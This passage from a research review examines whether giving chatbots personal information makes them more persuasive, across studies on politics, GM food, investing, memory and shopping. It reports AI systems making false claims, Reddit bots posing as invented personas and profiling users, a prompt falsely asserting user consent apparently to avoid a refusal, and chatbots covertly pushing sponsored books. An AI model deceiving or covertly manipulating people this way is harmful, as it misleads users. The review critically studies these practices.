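Many of the claims were false. Another version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, rated each claim for accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It judged 81 percent of the claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56 percent compared with 70 percent in Study 2, and 72 percent compared with 82 percent in Study 3.

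The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. In Study 2, the team told the largest Llama model that it could make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Its claims became slightly less accurate, and it was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, though that difference could be due to chance. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

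In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that a model's knowledge can be better on one side of an argument than on the other, so it may spread more falsehoods for one side even when told to be truthful.

### Two other studies of political persuasion

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had a language model argue against people's political views. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to their traits and beliefs, and some had a conversation with the model. Using one model for every version kept the tone and style consistent, which is difficult with human persuaders.

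People moderated their views after all of these, but neither targeting nor conversation worked much better than the generic message. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes this as a challenge to established theories of what makes political messages effective.

The two teams broadly agree on targeting. A gain of 0.43 pp would be too small to detect in most experiments, so we would expect to find no clear gain if Hackenburg and colleagues are right. The teams disagree about conversation, where Hackenburg's team says its results contrast sharply with those of smaller studies and cites Argyle and colleagues as the example. An advantage of 3 pp is also easy to miss in a small sample, and the design of the conversations may matter too. A model that spends its turns asking questions, as in deep canvassing, can lose the advantage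 of conversation.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change how people felt about candidates in a real election. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris model, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The team also found that the dialogues were persuasive about a ballot measure on psychedelics, where opinion was less polarised. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

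The 3.9 points is the effect of a whole conversation, including whatever the model knew or learned about the voter. The right comparison is therefore with the 8.34 pp for Hackenburg's basic prompt, not the 0.43 pp for personal information. The 3.9-point effect is unsurprisingly smaller, since most people have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about issues like high-speed rail.

In the manuscript that Lin and colleagues submitted to *Nature*, personalised replies were among the features associated with greater persuasion, along with politeness and arguments based on facts. This evidence was correlational, so it doesn't show that personalised replies changed anyone's mind. People who are open to persuasion may write more about themselves, which gives the model more to use in personalising its replies.

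### Why the GPT-4 debates seemed to show a larger effect

The GPT-4 debates conflict with Hackenburg's 0.43 percentage point result much less than they appear to. The 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4 with humans, so the right figure to compare with Hackenburg's is the corrected 48.7 percent increase in odds from the six facts.

The two results are also in different units. In the debates, the 81.2 percent increase corresponded to about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Converting the 48.7 percent at the same rate, on a logarithmic scale, gives an approximate gain of 6 points, with a confidence interval of about −0.5 to 12 points. A true gain of 0.43 points is within that range, so the two results don't contradict each other.

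Sample size can account for the rest. With 150 debates in each arm, a gain had to be about 6.5 points or more to be statistically significant, which is 15 times the average gain in the larger study. If the true effect is small, an experiment of that size will usually fail to detect it, and any estimate that does reach significance will greatly overstate it.

Chance is therefore enough to explain the gap, but the six facts could really have helped more in a debate than in a chat. There are several plausible reasons for this, and nobody has tested most of them directly.

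One possible explanation is the wording of the prompts, since only GPT-4's personalised prompt included an instruction to persuade its opponent. A team could check this by adding that instruction to the generic prompt and rerunning the debates.

The effect of personal information may also depend on reply length. A profile may help a model more when it is limited to a sentence or two than when it can make a dozen claims. To test this, researchers would have to vary both reply length and personal information in the same experiment.

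Another conjecture is that the debate format made personal information more useful, because GPT-4's opponents often argued for positions they didn't hold, whereas people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study expressed their own views. Timm and colleagues let people defend their own opinions in debates, but their study was too small to settle the question.

The last explanation is that models in the generic arm get similar information during the conversation. If someone says in their first message that they oppose high-speed rail because their village has lost its bus, a model without their survey answers now has nearly as much information as one with them. The length of the conversations is slight evidence for this. In both rounds of Study 1, people in the personalised arm sent slightly fewer messages on average under all eight strategies. With the basic prompt in the first round, for example,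 they sent 6.9 messages, compared with 7.2 in the generic arm. The generic models may have needed the extra messages to get information the personalised models already had. The personalised conversations could also have been shorter for some other reason, such as people having less to explain or losing interest sooner.

One-way messages offer a better test, because a model that sends only one message can't learn about the reader from their replies. If such learning were hiding a large benefit from giving the model personal information at the start of a conversation, that benefit should appear in one-way messages. Argyle and colleagues found no clear sign of it, and neither did Hackenburg and Margetts in their study of political microtargeting. This counts against the explanation, at least for the kinds of information those teams used and for a benefit large enough for them to detect.

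Hackenburg and colleagues already have data for a more direct test. About half of their 200-word messages were personalised, and the issues and outcome measures were the same as in the conversations. However, they analysed the effect of personal information only in the conversations. About 2,400 people read one of the messages, which by a rough calculation is enough to detect a gain of 2 percentage points from personal information, but not a gain of half a point.

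## Demographics, beliefs, background and style compared

The large British study found that personal information added only 0.43 percentage points to persuasion on average, but it couldn't show which kind of information helped. Several smaller experiments have varied the kind of information, with conflicting results. They also measure different outcomes. Some kinds of personalisation change how people rate a chatbot but not what they think, and others do the reverse.

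### Four prompts about genetically modified food

The most direct comparison comes from China, where many people distrust genetically modified (GM) food despite the scientific evidence that it is safe. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people discuss GM food with a chatbot running on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model. Participants first gave their age, gender, education and region, and answered five general questions about the risks of GM food. In all four groups, the chatbot's prompt began "You are an expert in the field of genetically modified foods." In three of the groups, the prompt had one more sentence.

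| Group | Sentence added to the prompt | Extra rise in attitude over the generic arm (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | | |
| Demographics | "The user you are facing is {demographics}" | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.23) | 0.49 |
| Risk perception | "The user has {risk perception} towards GMF" | 0.11 (−0.07 to 0.28) | 0.22 |
| Both | "The user you are facing is {demographics}, with {risk perception} towards GMF" | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.37) | 0.03 |

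Attitude is the average of four ratings, each from 1 to 7, of whether GM food is safe, economically valuable, harmless to the environment and ethically acceptable. The 0.19-point gain from both kinds of information is equivalent to about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

Across all four groups combined, attitude rose from 3.77 to 4.62, and willingness to buy, eat and share GM food rose from 3.59 to 4.61. These changes are large, but there was no control conversation, so it is unclear how much of them would have happened anyway. The willingness figure also can't be used to measure the effect of personalisation, because it combines people who had personalised conversations with people who didn't.

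The information about beliefs covered only how risky someone thought GM food was in general, not why. Participants in every group opened the conversation by telling the chatbot their main concerns, such as harm to ecosystems, and it answered them. The chatbot was therefore already tailoring its arguments to each person, even in the generic arm. Telling the model that someone has a negative view of GM food adds little once that person has raised a specific concern about it.

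### Did the combination really win?

Xi and colleagues suggest that demographics or risk perception alone are not specific enough to help, but that using both makes the replies more relevant and provokes fewer counter-arguments. They didn't test this explanation, and their results can be explained without it. The separate gains from demographics and risk perception add up to 0.17, close to the 0.19 gain from using both. Using both also did only 0.09 better than risk perception alone, which could easily be chance. One of the three estimates was significant at the usual threshold, and a standard correction for three comparisons would raise its P from 0.03 to 0.09.

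The groups' starting points weaken the result further. By the team's adjusted figures, the group with both kinds of information began 0.16 points below the generic arm and finished 0.04 points above it. Random assignment can easily produce a starting gap of that size, but a group that starts low by chance tends to rise again on its own, which could explain most of the apparent gain.

The team then split the sample by risk perception. Among the 257 people with more favourable views, the combination added 0.26 points (P = 0.01). Among the 556 who were more worried, it added 0.16, which was not significant. The team offers two explanations, which don't fit together well. One is that chatting with the AI had by itself already moved the worried group as far as it would go. The other is that their resistance comes from nationalism, conspiracy thinking and geopolitics, which a short chat about the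 science can't address.

Either explanation could be true, but there may be no difference to explain. The gap between 0.26 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that personalisation works better on people who are already favourable. In the favourable group, all three personalised arms also started 0.16 to 0.24 points below the generic arm and ended within 0.1 points of it.

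People in the personalised groups reported a slightly better experience with the chatbot. The team used this to check that the personalisation had worked, but a better experience does not mean that people changed their minds.

### Corrections that appeal to a false belief

Knowing someone's beliefs might even make a correction worse. *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction* (Lu, 2025) randomly assigned 1,435 US adults to four groups to compare AI-written messages targeting extraversion or pseudoscientific beliefs with a high-quality generic message and one unrelated to vaccines. According to Xi and colleagues, the AI-written corrections strengthened people's pseudoscientific beliefs.

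Xi and colleagues take this to mean that the effect of personalisation may depend on the issue, the method and the audience. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a correction would strengthen the belief it targets. Perhaps the message has to use the belief as a premise in order to appeal to it. For example, a message written for someone who thinks natural remedies are always better than drugs might say that a vaccine trains the body's natural defences. That person might think better of the vaccine but also feel surer that natural things are best.

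If this is what happened, the problem was treating a belief as a trait to appeal to. The debunking dialogues also used people's beliefs, but to argue against them. A direct test would give one group a message that appeals to the belief and another a message that rebuts it, then measure the belief and the attitude to vaccines separately. Until someone runs that test, borrowing is only a guess, and a single backfire could be due to chance.

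Conversations with vaccine sceptics have been more effective. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 sceptics either had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT or read a fact sheet that addressed common myths. The conversation reduced confidence in sceptical beliefs by 6.4 percent and intentions to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3 percent, while the fact sheet's effects were below 1.9 percent. As with the Trump and Kirk theories, the gap can't be attributed entirely to tailoring.

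### Background that bears on the decision

The best result for personal information in this group of studies comes from a study of financial advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 Americans with some investing experience rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and then rank the companies again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers chose them so that any order would be defensible. The model argued for an order the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

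In every group, the model received the participant's first ranking and their reasons for it. For half of the participants, it also received their age, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and values, with instructions to tie every reply to "at least one concrete fact of their life". The sequence of arguments and the evidence about the companies stayed the same.

With this background information, 59.2 percent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without it. They also moved further towards the model's order (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Unlike in most of the political and conspiracy experiments, facts about the person clearly made the conversation more persuasive, even though it already used their reasons.

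The effect appeared in only one of the two measures of persuasion. In the other, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company. The gap between the ratings of the model's top and last choices shifted in favour of the top choice by 27.6 points with the background information and 27.4 points without it. The personal details may have made people more willing to reconsider a close decision without making them like the model's top choice any more. The three companies were so evenly matched that a small shift in opinion could have changed their order.

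Participants who got the personalised arguments didn't rate the model as more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy, but they felt more influenced by it (5.20 compared with 4.46 on a seven-point scale). Rahman and colleagues conclude that noticing the personalisation may not be enough to protect people from it.

The personalisation can't have worked by finding the right investment for each person. The researchers rotated the assigned order, so the model might tell one 60-year-old teacher that her age and salary favoured company A, and another that the same facts favoured company C.

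*Personalized to Persuade* reports nearly the opposite result with the same model. In its experiment, 407 people in the UK (380 in an earlier version of the paper) read about a fictional city that needed a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they questioned GPT-5.4, which used the same pre-written arguments against the experts in every conversation.

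The researchers had the model explain its arguments in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies in half of the conversations. Independently of this, they gave it a warm tone in half of the conversations and a neutral tone in the other half.

When the tone was neutral, fitting the explanations to the person's background made the model about 7 points less persuasive, as measured by the drop in confidence in the experts. A warm tone without personal explanations reduced persuasiveness by a similar amount. The version with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the version with neither, but that difference could be due to chance. The versions had no detectably different effect on people's decisions. In each version, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor personal explanations changed how much people trusted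 the model.

Using personal background changed people's decisions in the investment study but not their ratings, while in the flood study it changed only the ratings. The flood researchers suspect that the references to people's backgrounds diluted the arguments. These references made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget itself. If a model compares a flood budget to the spare flour in a baker's cupboard, the baker may follow the point more easily but has no new reason to accept it. An investor's age and income, by contrast, affect how long they can wait for a return and how much they can afford to lose.

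Background may therefore help persuasion when it bears on the decision and hinder it when it is added only as a personal touch. This would fit both experiments, but they differed in many other ways, and no one has compared the two uses of background in a single study. Dilution can't fully explain the flood result, because the personal references added just as many words to the warm answers, where they did no harm.

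### Matching style and personality

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 match its style to the person's personality for half of the participants. With extraverts, for example, it was energetic and used exclamation marks and emojis. People noticed that the style suited them, but they moved no further towards the model's ranking than participants without the matched style. More of them changed their ranking (53.3 percent, compared with 40.8 percent), but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Matching the style also didn't make people trust or like the model more.

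A larger experiment tested personality more narrowly. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the model to be extroverted or introverted, and to argue for or against the proposition. They told it nothing about the participant, so it resembled some people only by chance. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a match without tailoring.

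Matching the model's personality to the person's had no clear effect on opinions. The extroverted and introverted models were equally persuasive overall, each shifting opinions by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, the opposite of what you would expect if people prefer a chatbot like themselves. Eder and colleagues suggest that a conversation may be hard to keep going when both sides are reserved.

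This adds to the doubts about trait matching. Like Matz and colleagues in most of their advertising studies, Eder and colleagues compared a match with a mismatch rather than with a generic version. That should make any effect easier to see, yet they found no effect on opinions. However, they studied only one trait, and speaking in an extraverted manner differs from choosing arguments that appeal to extraverts.

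Whether the model shared the person's opinion mattered much more. People rated a model that agreed with them as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. A company that relied on user ratings to choose the most persuasive chatbot could therefore pick the one that changed opinions least.

Part of this pattern comes from the measurement, because someone who already agrees with a model has less room to move towards it. Only 3 percent of participants had reached the end of the scale, though, so a hard ceiling can't be the main reason. A better explanation may be that people's answers vary from one survey to the next. Someone who happens to give an unusually favourable answer the first time will probably give a less favourable one later, and the experiment would count this as movement towards a critical model. Without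 a control conversation, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the arguments.

### Heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also adapt to signals people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset. The model argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In two of the conversations, it received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants didn't know this until halfway through the session.

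In the first half of the session, people rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across the whole session, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it had them (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

The shift in opinion would be almost 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, over 20 times the average gain from personal information in the British political study. This estimate is probably much too high because the sample was so small, and the interval includes a true effect of about 1 point.

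It's also unclear whether the signals themselves affected persuasion. When the model received them, its prompt also told it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply, and those instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. In a preliminary test with written responses, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion 99.6 percent of the time when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, and 15.1 percent of the time when it had only the instruction. The signals therefore changed what the model wrote, but that doesn't mean it inferred anyone's feelings correctly. It could treat a racing heart as anxiety when the person was excited or had just shifted in their chair.

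The model asked fewer questions when it had signals such as the person's heart rate. About 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent without the signals. Perhaps it was more persuasive with them because it was more assertive. Researchers could test this by giving the model someone else's heart rate. If opinions moved just as far, the gain would not come from sensing how the person felt.

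After participants learned about the sensing, the advantage in perceived persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points, but the effect on opinions did not clearly change. A warning might therefore make people find a chatbot less convincing without making them harder to persuade. However, the warning always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or practice could also have changed the ratings. The study was also too small to rule out a change in the effect on opinions.

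### Profiles of simulated people

Language models can also play the person being persuaded. In *Ψ-Bench*, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays a client with a given personality, background and way of speaking. Ten models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 itself, try to change the client's view in a debate, offer psychological counselling, or persuade the client to do a small favour. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scores the persuasive effect of each conversation on a nine-point scale.

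The persuading models normally work without the profile. When the researchers gave them the profile and told them to plan around it, their scores for persuasive effect rose by 18.24 percent on average, or a little under one point on the nine-point scale. This does not mean that 18 more people in every hundred were persuaded.

The researchers also gave two of the models a profile that belonged to a very different client, a check that the heart-rate study lacked. DeepSeek-V3.2's average score was 4.47 with no profile, 4.56 with the wrong one and 5.30 with the right one, so most of its gain depended on having correct information. In counselling, however, the wrong profile did almost as well as the right one (5.44 against 5.50, with 5.25 for no profile), so having any profile may have been enough there.

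In the debates, five models continued for six turns, and the judge scored each conversation after every turn. The score for tailoring to the client levelled off before the score for persuasive effect did. The models seem to have settled on an approach to the client fairly early and then become more persuasive by adding arguments.

The gain from profiles is much weaker evidence than a gain with human participants would be. A simulated client's behavior is driven by the profile in its prompt, so a persuading model given the same text has the instructions that its opponent must follow. A real person's survey answers are a far less complete guide to how they will react. The judge may also score replies higher for visibly fitting the profile, even if a human would find them forced.

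To compare the simulation with people, the researchers had five participants describe themselves and then hold 50 conversations with a persuading model. DeepSeek-V3.2 played each participant in matching conversations. The average scores for persuasive effect were similar, at 4.94 with humans and 4.77 with the simulations. But the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.45, so the simulation poorly predicted which conversations would succeed. The same judge scored both sets, and no participant reported whether they had changed their mind.

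In another check, the researchers removed the last message from real Reddit debates, had the simulated client write a replacement, and tested whether the judge's scores for the rewritten debates matched what the real people had decided. Given one debate that had changed someone's mind and one that hadn't, the scores would rank them correctly about 67 percent of the time with the profile and 60.5 percent without it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The profile made the simulation somewhat more realistic, but the simulation still missed much of what determines whether a real person is persuaded.

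## Information the system infers, remembers or draws out

Most of the experiments so far gave the model information that participants had typed into a survey. A chatbot in everyday use usually has to rely on what people have posted elsewhere, what they told it in earlier conversations, or what they reveal while asking for something else. Researchers know much less about how these sources affect persuasion. The most direct test was a secret experiment on Reddit, in which some AI-written replies drew on guesses about the person and others did not.

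### Guessing who someone is from their posts

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment makes them reconsider, they award it a symbol called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich answered 1,061 of these posts with AI-written comments, without telling anyone. They described the results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later took offline.

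The team randomly assigned each post to one of three arms. In the generic arm, the models saw only the post's title and text. In the personalised arm, they also saw another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, much the same details that GPT-4 had been given about its debate opponents. In the "community aligned" arm, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would match the forum's style.

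A model guessed the traits by reading the poster's last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, which instructed the model to look for "implicit clues", such as mentions of parenting or retirement for age, and slang or local sports teams for location. The model might classify someone who complained about nursery fees and the Chicago Bears in separate threads as aged 25 to 34 and living in Chicago. It could also answer "unknown".

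The draft does not report how often these guesses were right. The team could hardly have asked the posters without revealing the experiment.

The models then wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model compared the replies in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

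| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% (13 to 25) |
| AI, generic | 16.8% (12 to 23) |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% (5 to 14) |
| Human commenters | 2.7% (2 to 3) |

The inferred traits added 1.2 percentage points. If the three arms were about the same size, that is two more deltas in roughly 160 posts, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit.

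These figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team dropped any that later disappeared from the forum. Losing more than half the sample could distort the comparison if the type of reply affected which posts disappeared.

People on this forum explain their view in the post, so the models could answer the person's own reasons in both the generic and the personalised arm. As in several of the earlier experiments, the comparison shows what matching someone's traits adds when the model is already responding to their reasons. The small difference could mean that knowing someone's age and politics doesn't help much once a model has their reasons, or that many of the guesses were wrong. Checking the guesses against people's actual traits would help to tell which.

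The community-aligned replies did worst of the three, but their style may not be the reason. They came from a single fine-tuned model, while the other two groups of replies came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

The gap between AI and human commenters is much larger, but personal information doesn't explain it, since generic replies also did about six times as well as human ones. The AI accounts also had an unfair advantage because some invented personal experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The draft doesn't report how many deltas went to comments like these.

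These exchanges involved little conversation. The procedure in the draft ends with the account's reply and doesn't cover what happened if the poster answered. 404 Media counted more than 1,700 AI comments, compared with 1,061 posts in the draft, so the accounts may sometimes have continued the argument. But the experiment was still running when the team wrote the draft, so the extra comments could be on later posts. The result is most comparable to those for single tailored messages, although here the message answered something the person had just written.

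### The dispute over consent

The posters had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them afterwards. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

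This explains why the researchers didn't warn each poster, but not why they didn't ask the moderators, who have helped other researchers. The moderators say they would have declined (Ho, 2025), but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

The profiling is harder to defend than the arguments, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView invite strangers to disagree with them, but not to search their last 100 comments for signs of their ethnicity. The team also falsely stated in the prompt that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", perhaps so that the model wouldn't refuse. The moderators objected to the profiling and to the team's decision to add personalisation without a new ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

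Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect they are talking to bots.

The university's ethics committee warned before the study that it would be "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

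The researchers decided not to publish, and Reddit said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers later issued a fuller apology, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation but was concerned that the profiling might have broken data protection law.

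### What assistants remember

People tell chatbots about themselves, so the companies that run them don't need to search users' old posts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an analysis of memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users, found that the system had created 96 percent of the memories without being asked. Sensitive data appeared in 28 percent of the memories. Unlike someone who fills in a survey, a user may have little idea what an assistant has kept from months of chats.

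Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how an assistant's memories of its users affect them. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships, producing 4,960 conversations in all. The chatbot kept nothing between sessions for one group, received a summary of the earlier chats for another, and received a profile based on a long survey for a third. The team measured whether people were inclined to take the chatbot's advice. They did not measure persuasion towards a set position, because the chatbot had none to defend and let the participants lead.

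| Outcome | Change per day without personalisation | Difference with personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | None detected |
| Inclination to take its advice | +0.08 | Lower on the first day, by 0.34 with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile |
| How deep and intimate people said the conversation was | +0.11 | None detected |
| Disclosures counted in people's messages | +0.16 | Rose by a further 0.10 a day with memory |
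| Impossible suggestions accepted in a final task | Measured once | None detected |

The first three rows are in points on the team's rating scales, and the last two are counts. People in all three groups also found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the days went by. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure, more than personalisation, drove most of the changes they observed.

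That reading is reasonable for closeness, which grew at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. It is less certain for disclosure, because the topics also changed. The first topic on the team's list was what makes a healthy relationship, the fourth was a time when someone had hurt the participant, and the fifth was a difficult conversation they needed to have. If everyone received the topics in that order, people may have revealed more on later days because the topics called for it.

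### Advice, reliance and disclosure

The team suggests that personalised chatbots put people off at first because it feels intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they know it. This could explain why the survey group was reluctant to take advice on the first day, but it can't explain why the memory group was almost equally reluctant, since that group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. A likelier cause is the extra instructions on how to personalise, which were in both groups' system prompts.

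The survey group's inclination to take advice then rose faster than the control group's. The team estimates that the gap had narrowed by roughly half by the fifth day.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants to list unusual uses for a paperclip and offered a bonus for plausible ones. An AI assistant supplied 20 suggestions, of which 10 were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal or slicing loaves of bread. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did, within a margin of about 0.4 of a suggestion. The memory group did accept about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones, but this was one exploratory result among many. The task is also very different from relationship advice, and someone who doesn't trust a chatbot's ideas about paperclips might still follow its suggestions about their marriage.

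Memory may have led people to share more without noticing. Participants in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did, but by a model's count, their messages contained more disclosures as the days went on, especially opinions and personal experiences. The average count over the five days was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

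If this effect is real, a chatbot that remembers what people say would draw out more of their opinions and experiences, giving it more to remember and use when it later tries to persuade them. But this trial involved no attempts at persuasion, so we don't know whether the extra disclosures would make a chatbot more persuasive.

The survey profile had one advantage. After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable than before asking other people for advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers suspect that a chatbot working from a large bank of facts seems like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so a more natural substitute for one. This is speculative, but it suggests that the source of personal information can matter as well as its content.

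Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which giving a chatbot access to earlier chats made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool, but didn't make it more appealing.

### A shopping assistant with something to sell

Shoppers have a reason to tell a chatbot what they like, since it can't recommend much otherwise. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies what happens when the chatbot is also used to sell something. Salvi and Horta Ribeiro had previously worked on the GPT-4 debates.

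In one experiment, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone who picked at random would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. About 400 people used each version of the shop, and those in the chat versions talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

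| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detected the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat, told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is the average share of sponsored books among the books each person named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

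The conditions behind the 61 and 22 percent figures differ in both interface and aim. The neutral chat is a better baseline, and the gap between it and the persuasive chat is 34.4 percentage points. But the neutral chat showed the catalogue's own descriptions, while in the persuasive chat the model wrote a new description of every book. The gap therefore reflects both the instruction to sell and the model-written descriptions.

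The study can't isolate the effect of using what shoppers disclosed, because every chatbot could see everything the shopper typed and the researchers never told one to sell without using it. They did check the book descriptions afterwards for personalisation, defined as explicitly linking a book to the shopper's stated tastes or reading history. Three models labelled each description, and the researchers counted a tactic only when all three agreed. In the standard persuasive chat, personalisation was 65 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others.

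Conversations in which the model personalised only the sponsored books were 11.8 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than those in which it treated all the books alike (interval 3.8 to 19.8). Talking down the other books had a stronger association with sponsored choices, with an increase of 20.9 points when the model added caveats and warnings to them and 18.9 points when it described them flatly.

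The researchers acknowledge that these are associations, because the models chose their own tactics. As with the personalised replies in Lin and colleagues' study, the people who reveal most may simply be the easiest to persuade. The chatbot that hid its aim personalised about half as much as the standard one. Even if the association were entirely causal, that difference would account for only about 4 of the 20.5 points between them.

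The software searched the catalogue for five books that matched the request and picked one at random to be sponsored, so the chatbot wasn't using people's tastes to choose the book. It then had to find a link between that book and the shopper, much as the investment adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment could use the same salary to argue for any of three companies. A real advertiser could choose which book to promote to whom, and might do better.

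Researchers could measure the value of the disclosures by giving two chatbots the same sales instructions and the same five books, but letting only one see what the shopper had said.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion produced real conviction, because people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as everyone else to turn down a dollar and keep the book they had chosen. But in every version of the experiment, only 30 to 39 percent kept their book, which cost at least $2.99. The experiment therefore mainly shows how easily a chatbot can steer a choice that people don't care much about.

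It also shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion with more consent than the Reddit users gave. The participants had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and at the end the team told them about the sponsored books. About 5% of participants in the three persuasive versions then changed their minds about keeping their book.

### When the subject has to come up by itself

Shoppers ask a chatbot about the purchases it is meant to influence, but people rarely open a chatbot to have their politics changed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of the 3,160 participants a chatbot that, for eight weeks, secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and a third group had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive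 conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

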